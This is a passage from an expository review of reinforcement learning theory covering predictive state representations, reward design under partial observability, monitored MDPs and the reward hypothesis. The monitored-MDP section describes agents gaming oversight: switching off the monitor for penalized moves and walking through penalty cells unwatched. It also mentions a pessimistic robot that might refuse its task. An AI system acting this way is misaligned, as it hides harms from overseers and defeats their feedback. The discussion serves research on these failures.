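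A nonlinear PSR, which can combine predictions in any way, needs only two predictions. After the initial 1, each probability appears exactly twice in a row. The agent can therefore work out where it is in the sequence from the probability of a 1 if it resets now and the probability of a 1 if it resets after one more float.

The reduction in model size can be far larger. Singh and colleagues describe a ring of k bits in which the agent sees only the leftmost bit and can either flip it or rotate the ring in either direction. A POMDP needs 2^k states and a linear PSR needs as many core tests, but a nonlinear PSR needs only k + 1. With 20 bits, the nonlinear PSR needs 21 core tests, while the POMDP needs more than a million states.

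Singh and colleagues also point to an environment that Herbert Jaeger described in 1998, which has a rank of 3 but which no POMDP with finitely many states can model. Linear PSRs can represent more environments than these POMDPs because their weights can be negative, like the −0.1275 above, while a POMDP's transition and observation probabilities can't.

### Learning the predictions

PSRs may also be easier to learn. Littman and colleagues argue that the hidden states of an untrained POMDP are interchangeable, so the data don't show which state should represent what, and learning algorithms often get stuck. A test, by contrast, refers to things the agent can do and observe. Baisero and Amato report that researchers generally consider PSRs simpler to learn, and they cite many methods for learning them.

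The original results don't establish this advantage. Littman and colleagues left it for future work, and their algorithm for finding core tests requires a POMDP as input. An agent without a POMDP has to find a set of core tests and then estimate the weights, two problems that *Closing the Learning-Planning Loop with Predictive State Representations* (2009) calls discovery and learning. The most direct way to estimate p(t | h) is to reproduce the history many times and count how often the test succeeds, but that requires a way to restart the environment. An agent with a PSR doesn't have to store its history, but it still needs suitable data to learn the weights.

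### Agent states that leave something out

Belief states and PSRs both aim to keep everything that could help the agent predict its future observations. No agent could store that much about an environment as large as the web. Sutton and Barto, in the section on observations and state in the 2018 edition of their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, describe an environment that emits only observations, and the reward is a known function of them. The agent updates its state from its previous state, latest action and new observation. This state can be a belief state or a PSR, but it can also be a rougher summary, so the agent need not store everything.

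Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2021), in *Simple Agent, Complex Environment*, study how well an agent can do with a rough summary. They divide the agent state into three parts: a summary of the agent's current situation, what the agent has learned about the environment, and unrelated information, such as the reading of an internal clock. The designer supplies a fixed rule for updating the situation summary and a reward function that depends on this summary, the action and the observation. The reward can therefore depend on the past only through what the summary retains.

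In the main example, an agent runs a service station with room for one customer, who pays $1 on arrival. Slow service is free and has a 50% chance of finishing at each step. Fast service costs $0.50 and always finishes in one step. The number of new customers depends on the station's reputation, which depends on the longest wait among the last twelve customers. The situation summary records only whether a customer is present, so the agent never represents the station's reputation.

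The best policy is to always serve customers quickly, which earns $0.50 per step. Two simple agents never discover this. One estimates how many customers arrive under slow service and assumes the number will stay the same. The other occasionally tries fast service, but this barely changes the longest of the last twelve waits, so fast service appears to achieve nothing. Dong and colleagues' agent uses an optimistic form of Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation and adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. Over 200 simulations, it learned to earn more on average than slow service would have.

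Dong and colleagues also derive a guarantee for any environment, based on a quantity they call distortion. Two histories can leave the agent with the same situation summary but differ in the best discounted return it could get after the same action. The distortion is the largest such difference. In the long run, the agent's average loss per step, compared with the best possible policy, is at most four times the distortion. The time the agent needs to reach this bound depends on the number of situations and actions and on how long it takes to evaluate the best policy that uses only the summary, but not on the number of environment states.

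The guarantee's bound is useless once distortion reaches 0.25, because Dong and colleagues scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1, so no agent can lose more than 1 per step anyway. Distortion is measured on total returns, so it reaches that level easily. At the service station, rewards range from −$0.50 to $1. If a bad reputation costs the station even one customer's profit of $0.50, that is a third of the range, which is above 0.25. The agent may still do well there, but the bound can't be used to explain why. Whether a small agent can manage an environment depends on the summary, which in this theory the designer has to choose well.

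### Learning that never ends

An agent much smaller than its environment may never finish learning. Kumar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that an agent limited in how much information it can use may have reason to keep adapting even if the environment's rules never change. An agent with little memory may do better by relearning what matters now than by looking for one policy to keep forever.

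Elelimy, Szepesvari and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, base continual learning on histories and define the environment in terms of them, as Hutter does, but they make the reward a function of the action and the observation. They object to the MDP mainly because researchers who use it often assume that an agent can return to any earlier state, or that they can restart the environment. In an earlier version of the paper, Bowling and Elelimy (2025) note that switching to POMDPs wouldn't remove all their concerns, because POMDPs come with similar assumptions.

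Without restarts, it is hard to measure an agent's performance by comparing it with the best policy from the beginning, because an early choice may put a good outcome permanently out of reach. Elelimy and colleagues instead ask how much better the agent would have done by changing its policy in some systematic way from each history it reached. They call the average difference *deviation regret*.

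The example has two states and two actions, staying and switching. Staying brings a reward of 1 per step in state 1 and 2 per step in state 2. Switching brings a reward of −10 from either state, and the discount factor is 0.5. An agent that stays in state 2 gets a return of 2 / (1 − 0.5) = 4. If it has already moved to state 1, staying there brings a return of 2, while switching back and then staying in state 2 brings −10 + 0.5 × 4 = −8. Deviation regret therefore doesn't count staying in state 1 as a mistake, even though the agent would have been better off if it had never gone there. With a discount factor above about 0.92, switching back would bring the higher return, so staying in state 1 would count as a mistake.

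An agent can estimate deviation regret from its own experience if it always gives every action at least some fixed positive probability. Elelimy and colleagues accept that a lower deviation regret doesn't show that one agent is better than another, because agents that act differently end up in different situations.

Elelimy and colleagues tested the measure on a simulated swimming robot after removing the usual restarts. They trained it for 50 million steps with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and repeated the run with ten random seeds. Every agent began to learn, but all had failed by about 20 million steps. The researchers had saved copies of each agent's network during training. After an agent failed, the best saved copy would almost always have received more reward from the same point. The agent could therefore have represented a better policy, but it did not keep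 or recover it.

This is good evidence that deviation regret detects a real failure. It is less clear that the failure is related to modelling the world as states. The swimmer's physics simulator has an ordinary environment state, and Elelimy and colleagues didn't compare PPO with an agent designed around histories. A POMDP whose states are histories also doesn't require that the agent can return to an earlier state, so a designer could use deviation regret there too. Their proposal adds a reason to stop relying on restarts and a way to judge agents without them.

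They also call for benchmarks with no restarts and no obvious environment state for the agent to learn. Tang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Forager*, have since introduced a lightweight testbed for continual learning with partial observability. They write that most earlier experiments focused on whether agents lose the ability to keep learning, and used one-off setups with added changes the agent couldn't observe.

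### The case for hidden states

A designer might still prefer hidden states because they make a model easier to write and change. For example, the POMDP for the ring of bits has many states, but a designer can describe it in two sentences, without listing them, by saying how each action moves or flips the bits. The agent still has to maintain a belief state, which may be a very long list of probabilities, but the designer doesn't have to write it. Working out k + 1 tests and the functions that connect them takes more thought.

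Hidden states also make it easier to reuse parts of a model. Suppose the agent in the tiger problem gets a worse microphone, and listening now gives the correct side only 65% of the time. In the POMDP, the designer changes the observation probabilities for listening and keeps T and R the same. In the PSR, the same change affects the weights throughout. For example, the weights for hearing left twice change from 0.8725 and −0.1275 to 0.7725 and −0.2275. These weights change even though the tiger behaves as before, because the PSR does not represent the tiger's behavior and the microphone's accuracy separately.

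The reward shows the difference most clearly. Baisero and Amato call it "extremely unintuitive" to design PSR rewards by hand. To give the PSR agent the same expected reward as the POMDP agent for opening the right-hand door, the designer has to write

reward for opening the right-hand door = 33.57x − 123.57y

With x = 0.745 and y = 0.255, this gives −6.5, the same as the POMDP. With the worse microphone, the coefficients of x and y would have to be 138.33 and −228.33, even though the designer wants the same thing. The designer would find it hard to choose either pair of coefficients without first thinking about where the tiger is. Some rewards that are easy to write on states also have no exact equivalent in a PSR.

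## Rewards that depend on states the agent cannot tell apart

Suppose a lamp stands in a sealed room, and an agent outside can press its switch or wait. The agent receives the same blank observation after either action. The designer wants the lamp on, so the reward is 1 for every step that begins with the lamp on and 0 otherwise. This reward is easy to write in a POMDP, which needs only the states "on" and "off". Whether an experience-based model can match it depends on how the agent could find out whether the lamp is on.

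In the easiest case, the agent can determine the reward from the latest result. If the room has a window, each result can include whether the lamp was on when the agent acted. The designer can then attach a valence of 1 to every interaction that includes a lit lamp, and loses nothing by leaving out the states.

In the second case, the agent can work out the reward from its history, but what the reward depends on doesn't affect later observations. Suppose there is no window, but the agent knows that the lamp is off at first, so the lamp is on after an odd number of presses and off after an even number. A fixed valence can't express this reward, because every press brings the same blank result whether it turns the lamp on or off. A reward defined on whole histories can express it by counting the presses.

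In the third case, no history reveals what the reward depends on. Suppose there is no window and the agent doesn't know whether the lamp started on or off. If the designer gives each a probability of 0.5, the expected reward is 0.5 per step whatever the agent does. If the designer thinks the lamp is off with probability 0.9, the agent should press once and then wait. No observation could confirm or correct that 0.9, so the expected reward comes only from the designer's model.

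### Which rewards a PSR can express

A PSR keeps only what helps it predict observations, so it can't keep count of the presses. Baisero and Amato work out which state-based rewards a linear PSR can still express. They write the POMDP's reward as a matrix R, with a row for each state and a column for each action, and put the outcome vectors of the core tests side by side as the columns of a matrix U. A linear PSR computes the expected reward of each action as a weighted sum of its core predictions. If W holds those weights and b is the belief state written as a row, the PSR's expected rewards are bUW and the POMDP's are bR. The two agree for every belief if and only if

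R = UW

In other words, each column of R has to be a weighted sum of the core outcome vectors.

Valences always meet this condition. An action's expected valence is an average of fixed numbers, weighted by the probabilities of its observations. Each of these probabilities is an entry in the outcome vector of a one-step test, so the column of expected valences is a weighted sum of outcome vectors. The rewards in the tiger problem are not valences, because what the agent hears after opening a door is unrelated to what was behind it. They still meet the condition, because the tiger's position affects what the agent would hear if it listened. A PSR with as many core tests as the POMDP has states can express every reward on those states, so only smaller PSRs, which researchers value for their efficiency, can fail to do so.

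The lamp without a window is a simple example of this failure. There is only one possible observation, so every test succeeds with probability 1 from both states. Every outcome vector is therefore (1, 1), and one core test is enough. The reward for either action is (1, 0), which is not a multiple of (1, 1). Baisero and Amato's fallback is to choose the weights with the smallest squared error. Here that gives a weight of 0.5, which translates back into a reward on states of (0.5, 0.5). Under this reward, an agent that knows the lamp is off has no reason to press the switch, and if pressing reduced the reward even slightly, it would leave the lamp off forever. A nonlinear PSR would do no better, because the agent's predictive state is the number 1 after every history, so any function of it is constant.

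Conversely, every linear PSR reward has an equivalent POMDP reward as long as a finite POMDP can model the environment, because any choice of weights W defines a POMDP reward R = UW.

The "only if" half of the theorem requires that the agent can reach as many linearly independent beliefs as there are states. This is slightly stronger than the assumption in Baisero and Amato's proof, which is that the agent can reach every state. If the lamp is equally likely to start on or off, the agent may be in either state, but its belief stays at 0.5. A constant reward of 0.5 is then correct after every history, even though (1, 0) is not a multiple of (1, 1). An agent that knows the lamp is off at the start can reach two linearly independent beliefs, because each press moves it from certainty about one state to certainty about the other.

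### What the approximation does to the task

In Baisero and Amato's main example, an agent carries loads along the corridor of five cells. The agent receives a reward of 1 for picking up a load at the left end if it has none, and another 1 for dropping the load at the right end. It can tell whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between, but it never observes whether it has a load. The example belongs to the second of the three cases, since an agent that remembers which end it visited last knows whether it has a load.

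The load doesn't affect observations, so the loaded and unloaded states of a cell have the same entry in every outcome vector, and the PSR's five core tests can't distinguish all ten of the POMDP's states. The approximation therefore has to give both states of a cell the same reward. At each end of the corridor, one state should have a reward of 1 and the other 0, so the approximation gives both 0.5.

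Under the true reward, the best policy is to go back and forth between the ends. Under the approximation, the agent receives 0.5 for every step it spends at an end, loaded or not, so the best policy is to walk to one end and stay there. Baisero and Amato computed the best policy under each reward and found that the PSR's policy earned an average of 0.6 under the true reward, compared with 1.2 for moving at random and 4.5 for the POMDP's policy.

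They checked 63 standard problems and found that eight fail the condition. Two of the eight, the corridor and heaven/hell, are well-known problems that they added. The other six are among 60 problems from a public repository, so a fairer estimate of the failure rate is one in ten. In all eight, the approximation's largest error was at least half the largest reward, so none of the failures was mild. They could find optimal policies in a reasonable time for six of the eight. The table gives the average return of each policy under the true reward, over 1,000 episodes of 100 steps.

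| Problem | Random actions | POMDP policy | PSR policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| heaven/hell | 0.0 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| line4-2goals | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| load/unload | 1.2 | 4.5 | 0.6 |
| paint | −4.2 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| parr | 4.3 | 7.1 | 6.5 |
| stand-tiger | −122.3 | 49.2 | 0.0 |

The PSR's policy did worse than the POMDP's in five of the six problems. In the sixth, random actions did as well as the best policy, so no difference could have appeared.

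Baisero and Amato fix this with the reward-predictive state representation, or R-PSR, which adds expected rewards to the list of predictions. An *intent* is a test followed by one more action. For an intent, the agent predicts the probability that the test succeeds, multiplied by the expected reward of the final action if it does. Baisero and Amato also define a dummy action that has a reward of 1 in every state and that the agent can't take. When an intent ends in the dummy action, this product is just the probability that the test succeeds, so the same formula covers both observations and rewards.

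For the lamp, an R-PSR needs two numbers, the constant 1 and the expected reward x of acting now. Waiting leaves x unchanged, and pressing changes it to 1 − x. An agent that knows the lamp is off starts with x = 0, presses once to reach x = 1, and then waits forever, which is optimal and requires no hidden state called "on". The R-PSR is larger than the PSR, which needed only one number, but an R-PSR never needs more core intents than the POMDP has states. R-PSRs can express the reward of any finite POMDP, and in the experiments their policies earned the same reward as the POMDP policies, apart from sampling noise.

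An agent with an R-PSR still has to get its expected rewards from a designer's model or learn them from data that includes the rewards.

### Rewards that experience cannot teach

People often care about things they never perceive. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) gives the example of someone in Dominica who donates to the Against Malaria Foundation to save a life in Africa and usually never sees the result. A designer can give an agent a reward that depends on such things, but the agent may be unable to learn how to earn it.

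In Kosoy's first example, the agent knows the reward of every state but has two hypotheses about how its actions change the state. If one is true, the agent should always take the first action, and if the other is true, it should always take the second. Both hypotheses give the same probability to everything the agent can observe, so Bayes' rule never changes their relative weights. The agent can't do better by exploring, even though no mistake is permanent.

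One response is to replace the unseen reward with its expected value, given the agent's history and starting beliefs. The new reward depends only on things the agent knows, and every policy keeps the same expected return. However, it can take a lot of computation, and Bayesian regret, a common measure of learning, no longer reflects the agent's ignorance. Bayesian regret is the expected difference between an agent's return and that of a reference agent that knows the true environment from the start. Suppose the two hypotheses are equally likely, and the right action gives a reward of 1 and the wrong one gives 0. The reference agent gets 1 per step and the ordinary agent gets 0.5 on average, so the regret is 0.5 per step. After the replacement, both actions give 0.5, even for the reference agent, so the regret is zero although the agent still doesn't know which action is right.

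### Rewards that an experiment can estimate

Kosoy proposes defining rewards on "instrumental states" instead. An instrumental state consists of the probabilities of all future observations under every possible course of action, so two situations that no experiment could tell apart are the same instrumental state. An instrumental reward function must be continuous and respect mixtures, so a 50:50 mixture of two instrumental states has the average of their rewards. Kosoy proves that this is equivalent to the more practical requirement that there is an experiment which is certain to end eventually and whose expected score equals the reward at the moment the experiment began.

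In the PSR for the tiger problem, for example, the reward for opening the right-hand door is 33.57x − 123.57y, where x and y are the predictions for hearing the tiger on the left and on the right. The agent can estimate this reward without opening the door, by listening once and recording 33.57 if it hears the tiger on the left or −123.57 if it hears it on the right. The recorded number averages 0.85 × 33.57 − 0.15 × 123.57 = 10 when the tiger is on the left, and −100 when it is on the right. These are the true rewards for opening the right-hand door. Similarly, any reward that meets Baisero and Amato's condition is a weighted sum of test probabilities, so the agent can estimate it by running the tests.

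An experiment may destroy what the agent values, though. Kosoy imagines an agent that wants to make paperclips inside a closed box by using levers on the outside. It can open a shutter to look in, but doing so makes the machinery move chaotically and ruins any paperclips already made. To keep any paperclips, the agent has to leave the shutter closed most of the time, so it has to act for a reward that it rarely checks.

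Kosoy also proves a bound on regret for agents that see the state but don't know how the reward depends on it. For example, a robot has to sort gold and silver balls by weight. It can see which balls are gold but doesn't know whether gold is heavier, so it has to weigh some. The bound requires the expected length of such experiments to be limited. Kosoy leaves the case of hidden states for later work.

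If the agent knows that the lamp starts off, a reward that depends on whether the lamp is on is still not instrumental, because no experiment can reveal the lamp's state. It belongs to a wider class that Kosoy calls semi-instrumental, in which the reward may also depend on the observed history. An agent that loses count of its presses can never work out the value of this reward again. Kosoy's main reservation is that the wider class is too broad. For any policy, a designer could write a semi-instrumental reward that makes it optimal, for instance by rewarding the agent whenever it does what that policy would have done after the same history. Maximizing some semi-instrumental reward therefore doesn't show that an agent is pursuing a goal intelligently.

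The narrower class also excludes some sensible goals, because a difference the agent cannot observe may still matter to someone else. The lamp in the sealed room, for example, matters to anyone reading there. Kosoy compares a reward on indistinguishable states to valuing a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose existence makes no difference to anything. That comparison is fair if nobody could detect the difference. Kosoy's own example of an excluded goal involves a bodyguard robot that can save someone only by blocking a bullet and being destroyed. If the robot receives the same "dead" observation forever afterwards, all its futures after death are one instrumental state with one reward, whether or not the person survives. The designer can restore the distinction with a state-based reward, but the robot then has to accept that reward without being able to check it.

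### Showing the agent its reward

One remedy is to show the agent its reward at every step, as Murphy does by treating the reward as a special kind of observation. However, this can give the agent information about the state it would otherwise lack.

Suppose the lamp is equally likely to start on or off, there is no window, and the discount factor is 0.9. If the agent doesn't see its rewards, its expected return is 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5, whatever it does. If it does see them, it can wait for one step, learn from the reward whether the lamp is on, and press the switch only if it is off. Its expected return is then 0.5 for the first step, 0.9 × 0.5 for the second and 8.1 for all later steps, or 9.05 in total. By letting the agent see its rewards, the designer has effectively added a window and made the task much easier.

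Baisero and Amato object to earlier PSRs that include rewards in the agent's history, because an agent that sees its rewards can use them to infer the hidden state, which the usual POMDP doesn't allow. Rewards are also often available during training but not when the agent is in use. An agent that had learned to check the lamp by looking at its reward would then not know whether to press the switch.

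Theorists who study learning in POMDPs commonly avoid this difficulty by assuming that the reward is a known function of the observation, as Sutton and Barto do in their textbook's treatment of histories and states. The agent then learns nothing new from seeing the reward, because it could already compute the reward from the observation. But the assumption puts every reward in the first of the three cases. A guarantee that depends on it doesn't cover the lamp without a window, the corridor, or even the tiger problem in its usual form, where the agent can't tell from the sound after opening a door whether it found the tiger.

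### Rewards that appear only some of the time

Many agents see some of their rewards but not others. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) describes a household robot that gets feedback from its owner and from sensors in the home. If the robot spills water while the owner is out, it receives no penalty, but the owner still doesn't want water on the floor. The robot shouldn't conclude that spilling water is acceptable when nobody is watching, or that it can avoid penalties by breaking the sensors.

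A monitored MDP, or Mon-MDP, combines two processes. One is an ordinary MDP for the environment. The other, the monitor, has its own states, actions and rewards, and determines whether the agent sees the environment's reward. When the agent doesn't see that reward, it receives the symbol ⊥, which is different from a reward of 0. The agent sees the states of both processes, and its goal is to maximize the discounted sum of both rewards, including environment rewards it never sees. The monitor's reward may be negative, for example if monitoring uses up resources. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) notes that an ordinary MDP is the special case in which the agent always sees the environment's reward and the monitor has one state, one action and a reward of 0.

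Parisi and colleagues distinguish the Mon-MDP from a POMDP because the agent sees the state and can therefore explore deliberately, even when it can't judge its own actions. But a Mon-MDP becomes a POMDP if the designer treats the unknown reward function as part of a hidden state, and what the monitor shows as observations of it. A reward the monitor never shows then belongs to the third case.

How an agent treats missing rewards can change which behavior appears best. In one of Parisi and colleagues' examples, an agent can move back and forth between A and B or between B and C, and can choose whether the monitor shows its reward for each move. A round trip between A and B brings rewards of −10 and 2, and one between B and C brings −1 and 1, so the second is better. But an agent that counts missing rewards as 0 can switch off monitoring for the move that brings −10 and leave it on for the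 other, so the trip between A and B appears to earn 2. If the monitor instead shows every reward but limits it to the range from −1 to 1, as programmers often do in reinforcement learning, both trips appear to earn 0.

Parisi and colleagues tested several learning rules on a nine-cell grid, where the goal had a reward of 1, penalty cells had −10, and each monitored step subtracted 0.2. An agent that counted missing rewards as 0 walked through penalty cells unmonitored and asked for monitoring as it reached the goal. Another agent, which ignored every step without a visible reward, learned to ask for monitoring all the time. In a version where a button controlled the monitor, this agent moved at random whenever the monitor was off.

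The rule that worked in every version kept a running average of the rewards the agent had seen for each environment state and action, and used this average whenever a reward was missing. Parisi and colleagues prove that it finds an optimal policy in any finite Mon-MDP that meets three conditions: the agent can get from any joint state to any other, it can eventually see every environment reward, and the monitor shows either the true reward or nothing. An agent using this rule can take longer to learn than one that sees everything, and took up to twice as long when the rewards were noisy. A human monitor may not meet the third condition, particularly one who sees only part of the house.

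The rule works because the average depends on the environment's state and action but not on the monitor's state, so a penalty the agent saw while monitored also counts when it is unmonitored. The designer has to build in this separation. The agent couldn't learn it from experience, because by definition it never sees the rewards that would show whether an unmonitored spill is as bad as a monitored one.

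Exploration is also harder. A common method is to be optimistic about anything unfamiliar, so that the agent tries it and corrects its estimate. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) describes a case where this fails. A small coin is nearby, a large coin is further away, and the agent must press a button before it can see what either coin is worth. An optimistic agent gives both coins the same high value, so it takes the nearer one. Since it sees no reward, it never corrects the estimate. To learn what the coins are worth, it has to press the button first, even though pressing it is not part of the best policy.

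An optimistic agent will keep going back forever to look for a reward it can never see. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, call a Mon-MDP with even one such reward "unsolvable", because no algorithm can be sure of finding the best policy. The agent can't distinguish the real Mon-MDP from others that differ only in the rewards it never sees, so they aim for the policy that is best if all of those rewards are as low as possible. In their illustration, the agent can go up to some gold, right to a snake, or left to something it can never observe, which is either a snake or a more valuable treasure. The agent takes the gold because it assumes that the thing on the left is a snake.

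Their algorithm alternates between two kinds of episode. In one, the agent tries to see rewards it hasn't yet seen. In the other, it pursues the highest return, assuming the worst about rewards it still hasn't seen and staying optimistic about its other estimates. The algorithm needs both because a purely pessimistic agent might avoid an action before seriously trying to see its reward. They prove a bound on the number of steps in which the agent does noticeably worse than the cautious policy. The bound is proportional to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest nonzero probability of seeing a reward, so rewards that appear 5% of the time can require twenty times as many steps as rewards that always appear. They also show that this dependence is essentially unavoidable.

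Kazemipour and colleagues' algorithm beat the best earlier one in 43 of 48 benchmark problems and matched it in the other five. In a maze where the agent could never see the rewards of some cells, the new algorithm learned to avoid those cells, while the earlier one kept visiting them. When the monitor functioned only 5% of the time, telling the agent how the monitor worked reduced the steps needed to find the cautious policy by about 30%.

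The maze was a favorable test of pessimism because the unseen rewards were in fact −10, the lowest possible value. If one of those cells had held a treasure, the same policy would have missed it. The earlier algorithm also failed partly because its starting estimates were random, and Kazemipour and colleagues note that with pessimistic ones it would eventually have learned the cautious policy. As in the third lamp case, the pessimistic agent's behaviour depends on a number it cannot check, here the lowest possible reward, which the designer has to supply. With a limit of −10, crossing an unseen cell might be worthwhile to reach a large enough reward, whereas a limit of −1,000 could rule that out.

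An agent that assumes the worst about every reward it cannot see could also be useless. Parisi and colleagues imagine that nobody can ever monitor the household robot while it waters the plants. If the robot assumed the worst, it might refuse to water them. They would prefer it to learn that spilling water is bad while cleaning dishes, where it can get feedback, and then to water the plants carefully. This requires a reward model that generalizes from one situation to another instead of keeping a separate average for each state and action. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* also argues that a reward model is less widely applicable if the agent has to see the reward for every state and action. But a robot that generalizes relies on the two tasks being similar. If the owner minds water on the kitchen floor but not on the balcony, the robot will be needlessly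 careful with the balcony plants and will never receive feedback to correct this.

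## Which goals a reward on states can express

Even if an agent knows the environment state perfectly, a reward on states may not be able to express what its designer wants. Suppose a robot should visit room A and then room B, and the state is the room it is in. A Markov reward doesn't depend on how the robot reached its current room, so entering B brings the same reward whether or not the robot has been to A. Unlike in the example of the lamp in the sealed room, nothing is hidden from the robot, but the state doesn't record the order of its visits.

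Much of reinforcement learning assumes that rewards are general enough to express any goal. The computer scientist Richard Sutton stated this in 2004 as the reward hypothesis, which says that every goal or purpose amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a reward signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out the conditions a goal must meet for this to be true.

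### Five conditions on a goal

Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories. Since chance affects which history occurs, the preferences are defined over prospects, which are probability distributions over finite histories. One policy is at least as good as another if, at every history length beyond some point, it produces a prospect that is at least as good. The preferences don't refer to the environment, which only limits which histories can occur.

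The first four conditions are the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. Bowling and colleagues add the fifth.

| Axiom | What it requires | A goal that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good | Promote justice and mercy, with no view on how they compare |
| Transitivity | If X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z | Prefer room A to B, B to C, and C to A |
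| Independence | Mixing two prospects with the same chance of a third doesn't change their order | Deliver as many parcels as possible, using at most 5 units of energy on average |
| Continuity | If X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y | Deliver parcels, but never accept any risk of injury in order to deliver more |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step before two futures multiplies the difference between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that step | Visit A, then B |

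The energy limit breaks independence. Suppose a robot can deliver 4 parcels with 4 units of energy or 10 parcels with 8. The second plan exceeds the limit, so the first is better. Now suppose that under both plans there is a 50% chance that the robot stays switched off all day. The averages become 2 parcels with 2 units and 5 parcels with 4 units. Both are within the limit, so the second plan is now better.

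The rule about injuries breaks continuity. Delivering two parcels is better than delivering one, which is better than injuring someone. A gamble between delivering two parcels and injuring someone is worse than delivering one parcel if there is any chance of injury, and better if there is none, so no probability of injury makes the gamble exactly as good as delivering one parcel.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy the first four axioms exactly when some utility function u ranks all prospects by its expected value. The fifth axiom then says that for any step t (one observation and one action) and any futures X and Y,

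u(t followed by X) − u(t followed by Y) = γ(t) · [u(X) − u(Y)]

If Y is the empty history, with a utility of 0, this becomes

u(t followed by X) = u(t) + γ(t) · u(X)

If u(t) is the reward for step t, the utility of any history is a discounted sum of Markov rewards. Bowling and colleagues prove that the five axioms are necessary and sufficient for this. Their discount factor may vary from step to step, so the fixed γ of an ordinary MDP is a further restriction. The observations can be the designer's rather than the agent's, and if the designer observes the environment state, the reward is state-based.

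"Visit A, then B" breaks the fifth axiom because entering B is only as good as entering some other room C if the robot hasn't been to A, but better if it has, and no factor can turn a difference of zero into a positive one. The goal satisfies the other four axioms, which are enough for a reward that depends on the whole history. The reward for each step is the utility it adds to the history before it. Adding memory therefore lets a reward express a goal that breaks only the fifth axiom, but not one that breaks any of the others, because no utility function represents such a goal even on whole histories.

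Someone could defend the reward hypothesis by calling any goal that breaks an axiom irrational. This is persuasive for circular preferences, but wanting to visit A before B is not irrational.

### Tasks that no Markov reward captures

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, take the environment and its states as given and ask which tasks a designer can express with a Markov reward. They consider three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, and a partial ranking of histories of a fixed length. The policies are deterministic and have no memory. A reward expresses a set of acceptable policies if all of them are optimal from the starting state and no others are. It expresses a ranking if the returns come in the same order. They prove that, for each kind, there is an environment and a task in it that no Markov reward can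 express.

The proof uses two states, 1 and 2, and two actions, a and b. The policy ab takes a in state 1 and b in state 2, and the other three policies are named the same way. The agent starts in state 1. The designer wants the agent to take different actions in the two states but doesn't care which action it takes in which state, so ab and ba should be optimal and aa and bb should not.

Suppose some Markov reward makes both ab and ba optimal. With V(s) as the best expected return from state s, as before, let

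Q(s, x) = R(s, x) + γ Σₛ′ T(s, x, s′) V(s′)

be the expected return from taking action x in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Q(s, x) can't exceed V(s), and a policy is optimal from every state exactly when Q(s, x) = V(s) for every action it takes.

1. Since ab is optimal, Q(1, a) = V(1) and Q(2, b) = V(2).
2. Since ba is optimal, Q(1, b) = V(1) and Q(2, a) = V(2).
3. Both actions are therefore optimal in both states. The policies aa and bb take only optimal actions, so they are optimal too, which contradicts the task.

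Steps 1 and 2 assume that the agent reaches state 2. If ab never reaches it, its choice there makes no difference, so aa earns as much and is still optimal. The same holds for ba and bb. The task is therefore impossible to express with a reward, whatever the transition probabilities and discount factor.

Such goals are plausible. A designer may want a robot to keep to the same side in every corridor without caring which side. Abel and colleagues give the example of a grid agent that should always move in the same direction. With a reward on states, if always moving left and always moving up are both optimal, so is switching between them.

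*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026), a recent overview, informally restates the theorem as if every finite environment had a set of acceptable policies that no reward can express. The original theorem establishes this only for some environments. The stronger version fails in an environment with a single state, because the designer can give a reward of 1 to each acceptable action and 0 to the rest.

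For a particular task and environment, Abel and colleagues have an algorithm that finds a suitable Markov reward or shows that there is none. It relies on the fact that a policy's return is a weighted sum of rewards, where the weights are the discounted numbers of times the policy takes each action in each state. In the two-state task, suppose every action moves the agent to the other state and γ is 0.9. The agent then makes 5.26 discounted visits to state 1 and 4.74 to state 2, so the returns are

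ab: 5.26 R(1, a) + 4.74 R(2, b)
ba: 5.26 R(1, b) + 4.74 R(2, a)
aa: 5.26 R(1, a) + 4.74 R(2, a)
bb: 5.26 R(1, b) + 4.74 R(2, b)

The algorithm treats the rewards as unknowns and writes the task as equations and inequalities between returns. It then uses linear programming to maximize the gap between acceptable and unacceptable policies. Here the returns of ab and ba always add up to the same total as those of aa and bb, so the largest possible gap is 0 and the algorithm reports failure. For the same reason, it would still fail if ab and ba could have different returns, as long as both had to beat aa and bb.

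The algorithm needs to compare only some pairs of policies. For example, with four states and three actions there are 81 deterministic policies, but if only one is acceptable, the algorithm compares it with just the eight that differ from it in a single state. A policy that does better than those eight also does better than the rest. The running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem, provided that rewards can be any number. If the designer can use only a few values, such as 0 and 1, the problem becomes NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient algorithm.

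Abel and colleagues ran the algorithm on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, with 200 sets for each setting. In nearly every setting some sets were inexpressible, and the proportion grew as the policies in a set became less alike. This shows that the two-state task isn't a rare exception among all possible tasks, but it is weaker evidence of how often designers run into the problem, since people don't choose their goals at random.

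One of Abel and colleagues' other examples is less convincing. In it, the agent never reaches the second state, but the designer accepts only policies that would take a certain action there. No reward can enforce this, because what the policy would do in that state never affects the return. Bowling and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that two policies that produce the same histories are equally good.

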